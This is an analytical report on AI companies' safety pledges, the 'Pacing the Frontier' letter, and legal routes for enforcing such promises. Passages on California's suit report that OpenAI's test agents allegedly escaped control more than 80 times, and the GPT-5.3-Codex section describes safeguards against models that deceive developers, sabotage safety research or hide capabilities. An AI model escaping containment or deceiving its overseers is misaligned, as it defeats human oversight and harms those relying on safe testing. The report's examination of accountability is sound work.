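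*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, attracted both personal signatures and company endorsements, so the two can be compared. Its signers write that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities*.

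The letter's site describes it as a statement from "employees of frontier AI companies". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison counted them. Of the first day's signatories, 867 gave a name and 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signers on the first day | Share of the list | Estimated share of the workforce that evening |
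|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The workforce shares come from Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprinted. Trask counted signatures slightly later in the day (546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google) and divided them by rough headcounts from LinkedIn. The Google share is probably too high, because Trask's headcount of 10,219 appears to be for Google DeepMind, while the signatures come from anyone who gave Google as an employer, including a security officer at Google Cloud. The 199 signatories would be a small fraction of 1% of everyone who works at Google.

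Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Most of them had had only a few hours to see the letter, so the missing signatures are weak evidence of their views. Senior people were more likely to sign, and Mowshowitz remarks that the proportion of signers among the biggest names was far above the 4% average across the three companies.

Few of the signers could have committed their employers to anything. The list includes recruiters, sales staff and one of OpenAI's lawyers. The anonymous signers can't commit anybody, because the public doesn't know who they are. One OpenAI researcher is listed as Roon, his online pseudonym. He says he signed with his real name and the organisers preferred the pseudonym, a substitution nobody would make in a contract.

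Two chief executives were on the first day's list, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Tantum Collins of Inherent, a much less prominent company. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, soon joined them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk' before Altman's White House*. In his comment on the letter, he warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI did not sign. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk were not on the first day's list either, though Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer was, and its co-founder Shane Legg signed later.

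Altman's absence from the petition's list of signatories is a poor guide to OpenAI's position. He told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed. In a podcast interview released the same day as the petition, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt, in a way that did not look like collusion between the labs.

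### What OpenAI and Anthropic said as companies

Anthropic posted on X: "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." The company evidently didn't regard Amodei's signature as its own, since it stated its support separately. It also said that its research on AI systems that improve themselves, published the month before, pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development "so society can prepare".

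Anthropic went further than the letter in two respects. It told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow" the frontier, as quoted in Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, whereas the letter asks only for tools to pace it. The letter also limits its request to *automated* AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building AI. Anthropic dropped the word "automated", so its sentence covers AI development in general. But the company left out the letter's warning about losing control and its point about competition. It also didn't specify in its post who should build the tools, although the letter is a request to the US government.

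OpenAI was more cautious about timing. It wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The letter puts that point closer, saying that the companies "could be close" to automating research and that the world lacks the tools "today". The 2023 pause letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI statement containing "at some point" and said that the point had come.

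OpenAI also left out loss of control and competitive pressure. The signers want the US government to support an international effort, while OpenAI hoped to contribute to an effort led by the US government, with other AI companies and open-source developers taking part, and didn't mention other countries. That difference could matter if the government prefers a national scheme, since OpenAI could join one without contradicting its post.

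News outlets fairly called this post an endorsement, but in the version Mowshowitz reprints, OpenAI never says it supports the petition. OpenAI's hope to contribute is the only statement in either company's post about what the company itself might do. An outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had failed to act on it, because OpenAI could contribute nothing and say that the government never led any work to contribute to.

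The endorsements committed each company to a public position under its own name. For example, an Anthropic lobbyist who told Congress that nobody would ever need to slow AI down would be contradicting her employer. But neither company said anything about how fast it would train its own models or when it would release them.

### Meta's chief scientist and Meta's chief executive

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the letter and commented that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for". The Next Web, citing the New York Times, reported that on the same day Zuckerberg criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean abandoning American values. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* attributes a similar remark to the Wall Street Journal. Zuckerberg repeated the criticism in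 an essay on Meta's site, where he found it surprising that so many AI developers were "so filled with doom". CBS News covered the essay in August in *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*.

Meta declined CNN's request for comment on the letter, though it had backed the open-weights letter as a company a few days earlier. A senior title gives its holder some apparent authority, but nobody could reasonably have thought Zhao was committing Meta to pacing while the man who controls the company was publicly complaining about the people who wanted it. Zhao was still free to sign, and 61 of his colleagues also signed on the first day.

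Zuckerberg didn't reject the letter's request, at least in these remarks. Someone can dislike gloomy talk about AI and still want governments to be able to slow it in an emergency. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he mainly objects to concentrating power. He calls it "inherently problematic" to think that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. Still, the essay makes it hard to read the Meta job titles on the list as a sign of Meta's position.

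### A letter that nobody can breach

The letter does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. Anthropic could therefore have released its most powerful model the next day without Amodei or the company breaking a promise.

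Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The objection is reasonable when aimed at Amodei, who has more say over Anthropic's pace than almost anyone. It is weaker against an engineer who can't stop anything, and the letter does include a reason why companies hesitate to stop alone. Still, Amodei could have promised something smaller, for example that Anthropic would publish a plan for slowing down if its rivals did the same. The letter he signed leaves all the work to governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this gap, since he said in his comment on the letter that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

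A company that wanted to act on its employees' letter would also have trouble working out what they wanted, because people who signed the same request held different views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, could imagine needing "an indefinite ban on AI development" in the near future. According to the site, comments are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views.

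Altman, who hadn't signed the letter, later gave more detail about his own company's conduct than the letter gives about any signer's. In a September statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that by pacing, OpenAI does "not mean 'stopping'" but does mean accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. He said that OpenAI now draws up a safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to proceed, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He also thought that labs needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. An outsider could ask to see the safety case for a particular run, whereas Pacing the Frontier gives outsiders nothing comparable to request. But Altman described a current practice and didn't promise to continue it.

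### DeepMind's pledge on autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. Its signers asked governments for laws against such weapons, much as the signers of Pacing the Frontier later asked for tools. Because those laws didn't exist yet, the signers also committed to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons, so a signer that built one would plainly have broken its word.

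Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. The institute's announcement named it among more than 160 companies and organisations, separately from some 2,400 individuals. Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also signed as individuals. Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, did not sign. A parent company and its subsidiary are separate legal persons. The subsidiary has no authority to make promises for its parent, but the parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors, change its plans or give the work to another part of the group.

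For several years the gap mattered less because Google had its own company-wide rule. In June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

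Google did not break the 2018 pledge by dropping its own rule against weapons, because dropping the rule is not the same as building a weapon. But the change left DeepMind's signature with much less support from other safeguards. If Google Cloud sold a DeepMind model to an army for use in an autonomous weapon, Google could say that it never signed. DeepMind would have to argue that it had not "supported" the weapon by making the model, which would be difficult if it knew about the sale.

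DeepMind's own employees had already worried about what Google did with DeepMind's technology. Time reported in August 2024 that about 200 of them had signed an internal letter asking the company to end its involvement with military organisations, because Google was selling cloud and AI services to militaries. By then DeepMind had also changed since signing the pledge, as Google had merged it with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hundreds of researchers from Google Brain now worked for a signatory, though nobody had asked them about the pledge.

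The pledge would have been stronger if Google had signed it, or if DeepMind had let the rest of the group use its technology only on terms that ruled out such weapons. An outsider who sees a familiar name on a list should therefore check which company in the group signed and which one sells the product.

### The Business Roundtable and the missing board votes

The best evidence on whether chief executives consult their boards before signing comes from outside AI. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published its *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* with 181 signatures, each with a title and a company name. The association had previously held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, the chief executives declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", including customers,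 employees, suppliers and local communities.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubted that the statement would change much. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they wrote to the companies involved and asked them to identify the highest-level decision maker who had approved signing. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it and one said it had.

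Boards normally decide on major changes in a company's purpose. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives probably hadn't seen the statement as a major change, and so hadn't meant to bypass their directors by signing it. The survey's obvious weakness is that only just over a quarter of the companies answered. But the companies that didn't answer were probably no more likely to have had board approval than those that did, because a company whose board had formally approved the statement would have had a good answer to give and more reason to reply.

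The same researchers' follow-up paper, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), covers documents from 128 American public companies that had joined the statement. Many had since updated their governance guidelines, but generally without adding anything that improved the position of stakeholders, and directors' pay was still tied to the share price. When shareholders filed proposals asking what the statement required, most of the companies that responded said it required no changes. This is stronger evidence than the survey because it comes from the companies' formal documents and doesn't depend on who chose to answer a letter.

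Studies of the signers' conduct suggest something similar, but they are harder to interpret. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that signers had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in their industries, and had spent more on lobbying. Much of this happened before anyone signed, so it can't show how signing affected the companies. Companies may have signed because their reputations needed it, which would reverse the usual selection effect, where well-behaved companies sign and make a pledge look effective. A 2020 study by the consultancy KKS Advisors found that signers responded no better on average than other large companies to the pandemic and to inequality.

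Colin Mayer of Oxford, defending the statement, argued that Bebchuk and Tallarita had set shareholders against stakeholders when the two needn't conflict, and that companies should commit themselves to a purpose through their legal and governance arrangements. His argument supports the idea behind the statement, but it also implies that a chief executive's signature is not enough to carry it out. The companies themselves told shareholders that they already took care of their stakeholders, so there was nothing for a board to approve. If they were right, the chief executives stayed within their authority when they signed, and their companies had no reason to do anything differently afterwards.

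## Can the law hold a company to what it signed?

The 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord carry no penalties of their own, but a company that breaks one may still violate the general rules on contracts, advertising or share sales. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws for developers of the most capable models.

| Legal route | Who can bring a case | What a breach can cost | Use so far against an AI company over a safety promise |
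|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or promissory estoppel (US) | The person who received the promise | Damages, sometimes an order to perform | Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI comes closest |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only | A binding order; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order | Inquiry confirmed in September 2026 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation in public cases | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026 |
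| Securities fraud (US) | The Securities and Exchange Commission, prosecutors and investors | Damages, fines, repayment of profits | No well-known case |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities; also competitors and consumers, depending on national law | Varies by country; up to at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, in coordinated cases | No well-known case |
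| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | A watchdog's accusation against OpenAI; no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

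### Contracts and reliance

For a promise to form a contract, the other side must give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The US government gave the companies that signed in July 2023 some good publicity, but it didn't promise them anything. The companies also described their commitments as voluntary, so it would be hard to persuade a court that they meant to create a contract.

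Courts have occasionally enforced a promise made to the whole public. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of the 1890s, a company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. Elizabeth Carlill used one, caught influenza and won her £100. The advertisement was an offer, and she accepted it by following the directions. The Seoul signers didn't offer anyone anything in return for an action, so members of the public have no offer to accept.

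A published safety framework looks more like a privacy policy, which American courts have often refused to treat as a contract. In 2004, federal judges in Minnesota and North Dakota dismissed contract claims from passengers who said that Northwest Airlines had given their data to the government despite its published policy. The judges regarded the policy as a general statement about how the company operated. The Minnesota judge also noted that the passengers didn't claim to have read it.

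American courts can sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who received it gave nothing in return, under a rule called promissory estoppel. The company must have made a clear promise that it should have expected someone to rely on, that person must have relied on it, and enforcement must be necessary to prevent injustice. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman had asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted, and a Yahoo executive phoned her and said the company would deal with them. A federal appeals court let her claim over that promise proceed because the promise was a specific assurance to one person about one problem.

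Hugging Face would find this much harder if it sued OpenAI over the hack in July 2026. It would have to show that OpenAI had clearly promised to contain its models and that Hugging Face had relied on that promise. It could argue, for example, that it had spent less on its own defences, but few security teams would want to admit that in court.

Elon Musk tried both routes in February 2024, when he sued OpenAI in a California court over what he called its founding agreement to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He could at least point to money he had given OpenAI. He withdrew the suit in June 2024 and later sued again in federal court. But his dispute was about OpenAI's mission and corporate structure, not a public safety pledge.

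Contract law is much more useful when a government has something the company wants. In 2025, OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to block its restructuring. Bonta cleared the plan and signed a binding agreement that committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report. The White House could have sought something similar in 2023 by making the commitments a condition of government AI purchases.

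### Deception and the FTC inquiry

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

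The FTC has brought this kind of claim over a voluntary industry code before. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code required members to disclose how they collected and used data. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it wouldn't track them with advertising cookies, and then tracking them. The agency also charged Google with misrepresenting its compliance with the code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

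The FTC could demand a fine because an order from an earlier case already forbade Google to misrepresent its privacy practices. A company that breaks section 5 for the first time usually gets such an order and no fine. Breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion over violations of its 2012 order. So the law might do little about an AI company's first broken pledge but make later ones much more expensive.

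The test also fits AI safety pledges less well than privacy promises. A Safari user who wants to avoid tracking obviously cares what Google says about cookies. It is harder to show that someone bought a ChatGPT subscription because OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. And a promise about the future isn't deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have to show that the promise gave people a false impression, for example that the company already had a working safeguard. "We test dangerous models in an isolated environment" is easier to prove false than "we intend to give priority to safety research".

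The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer. A senior official told reporters that it covered allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena.

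The demands cover documents about safety incidents and safeguards as well as some marketing materials, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These records would suit a deception case, since the agency can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. But the FTC hasn't said that it is examining any signed pledge. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, points out that it also hasn't said whether it has found a violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in promoting American industry than in regulating it.

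### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a large number of people.

The first claim depends partly on what OpenAI said about itself. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Meanwhile, the complaint alleges, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing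 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The lawyers open their case with OpenAI's descriptions of its own monitoring and test environments. These are specific enough that the company's records could show them to be false, so the lawyers don't need its signature on the Seoul commitments, which would add little.

OpenAI may argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI risk, which the US Constitution protects. Nike made this argument when an activist sued it under the same California law over how it had answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike, holding that a company can be liable for false factual statements about its own operations if it makes them to promote sales. Nike settled the following year, and the US Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution protects such statements.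 Under the California ruling, Altman's signature on the extinction statement is protected because it expresses an opinion about a danger, but a claim about how OpenAI runs its tests may not be.

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 a violation, but the total was large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

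No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had found. He also said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other labs had the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its testing wasn't unreasonable, but any inaccurate statement about that testing would still be inaccurate.

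### Investors and puffery

A broken pledge can also mislead a company's investors. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, an investor has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones.

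Companies often reply that the statement was puffery, meaning praise or good intentions so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Hewlett-Packard won with this argument in 2017. It had promoted its ethics code, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the company found that he had broken it. A federal appeals court held that the code set out aspirations and didn't promise that everyone at the company would follow it.

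An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, and investors sued the company over its earlier claims about safety. Massey had published accident figures and presented itself as a leader in mine safety. In 2012 a judge let the case proceed, and Massey later settled for $265 million.

Most sentences in the White House commitments are closer to Hewlett-Packard's code than to Massey's accident figures. "Commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, would be easy to defend as puffery. A company would take a much greater legal risk by saying it had tested every model before release when it hadn't.

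The rules are stricter for a share prospectus such as Anthropic's. People who buy the shares can sue the company over a false statement of material fact in the registration documents without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to cut a safety promise from a prospectus, or to add warnings that the company might not keep it.

### Europe's rule on broken codes

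European consumer law has a rule written specifically for companies that break codes they have joined. Under article 6(2)(b) of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if four conditions are met:

1. the company has undertaken to be bound by the code;
2. the commitment is firm, capable of being verified, and not just aspirational;
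3. the company has indicated in its commercial dealings that it is bound by the code;
4. the breach is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, such as buying a subscription.

The White House promise to publish a report with each major new model would probably meet the second condition, as would the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before a particular summit. The White House promise to prioritize research on harms to society would not meet it.

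The third and fourth conditions are harder. Anthropic (2026) lists several pledges on its transparency site, including the Seoul commitments, and says it is "meeting and working towards" them. A consumer authority might take this as telling customers that the company is bound by them. Anthropic could answer that "working towards" a commitment doesn't mean it has been met, and that the page affects hardly anyone's choice of chatbot. These objections are probably why no European authority appears to have used the rule against an AI company over a safety pledge.

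Since 27 September 2026, EU law has required any company that advertises its future environmental performance to have clear and verifiable commitments, a detailed and realistic plan, and regular checks by an independent expert. These rules cover an airline that promises to be carbon neutral by 2040, but not a company that promises never to release an AI model above its risk threshold.

### What signing the EU code changes

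The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works differently because the AI Act already imposes the underlying duties, whether or not a company signs the code. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

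A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code's measures. A company that hasn't signed has to persuade the European Commission that some other method is adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A signer that breaks the code loses its easiest defence, but it doesn't necessarily breach the Act, because it may have met its legal duty in another way.

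The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third requires companies with the most capable models to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which each company chose most of its framework's content.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The large Chinese developers were also missing from the list.

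During the first year, the AI Office treated signers that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The invented company with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If skipping a safety test carried a 5% chance of that fine, the expected fine would be $75 million, well above the $19.2 million the company would lose by waiting two weeks. Actual fines are usually much lower than the maximum, and a fine in the first few months would have been unusually quick.

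### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

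The framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, model weight security and use of outside evaluators, among other topics. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so a customer or a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade the state to act.

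SB 53 therefore covers a signed promise only if the company writes it into its framework. Suppose Example AI signed the Seoul commitments and so promised not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. Its California framework says only that it "may consider" a pause in that situation. If Example AI then can't keep the risks below its thresholds, considers a pause and continues development anyway, it has broken the Seoul promise, but the attorney general can't show that it broke its framework.

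Real frameworks contain a lot of wording like this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them and found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, but a court enforcing SB 53 would start from the same text. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

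One rule in SB 53 extends beyond the framework. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If Example AI falsely told reporters that it had paused development under the Seoul commitments, the attorney general could act on that statement. The rule wouldn't apply if the company kept training and said nothing.

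New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It allows a higher penalty for repeat violations than SB 53 does, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws may be changed or overridden. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

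### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. It interpreted the framework as requiring OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment if a model was rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the framework's standard.

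OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the safety report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said its tests hadn't shown that the model had this ability, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

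The first disagreement is about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that later helped organise Pacing the Frontier, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if they were, OpenAI wrote them and could have clarified them before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a company may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

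The second disagreement is about what the model could do. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also says in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model that does this with a person steering it might still lack long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. But OpenAI was relying on an exception, and neither it nor anyone else could properly check whether that exception applied.

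The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, experts again doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models used inside the company, according to Fortune (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI that November, but the caption of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The older laws let him ask for changes to OpenAI's practices without first settling what OpenAI's framework meant.

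Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine for one violation with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. But a judge might find several violations, and a public ruling would embarrass the company.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic already had a detailed safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, when California passed SB 53. On 19 December 2025 it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it plans to comply with the law. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

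Anthropic said it would use the compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The scaling policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond or differed from the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk of AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework, probably because the EU code requires signers to assess that risk.

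Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the scaling policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Nobody can enforce the detailed promises in the scaling policy, and the compliance framework, which is enforceable, leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Gallagher argues that Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

The case for having two documents is reasonable. If the state can fine a company for breaking any sentence in its framework, the company's lawyers will want fewer and vaguer sentences. With a separate voluntary policy, the safety staff can still set ambitious goals and revise them as they learn more. If Anthropic had been forced to use one document for both purposes, it might have cut the scaling policy down. SB 53 gives every developer this incentive, since it penalises companies for breaking detailed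 promises but not for declining to make them.

But the arrangement fits awkwardly with Anthropic's reasons for supporting SB 53. The company wrote that the law would keep labs from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models became more capable or competition increased. Two months later it dropped the scaling policy's promise to pause. It did so openly, which isn't what it had warned against. But the promise was in the voluntary document, so Anthropic could drop it without changing the framework that California enforces.

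A false claim to be following the scaling policy could still count as a misleading statement under SB 53 or section 5. The legal difference between the two documents matters most for risks that appear in only one of them. Anthropic's July 2026 summary lists automated research in key fields, including AI development, among the thresholds in the scaling policy but not among the risks in the compliance framework. If Anthropic crossed that threshold without the safeguards it had promised, the attorney general would probably have to find a false statement about it before he could sue under SB 53.

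## Did the signatories do what they promised?

There was no official check on the 2023 White House commitments, so two years later Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 signers on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. They used only information the companies had made public by the end of 2024.

Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then settled the other 117 by discussion. Scoring by coin toss would have produced agreement about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

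The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score | Some of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks for AI-made images and audio | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no such models |
| Reports on new models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
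| Research on harms to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium; two gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every kind of risk in the text |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
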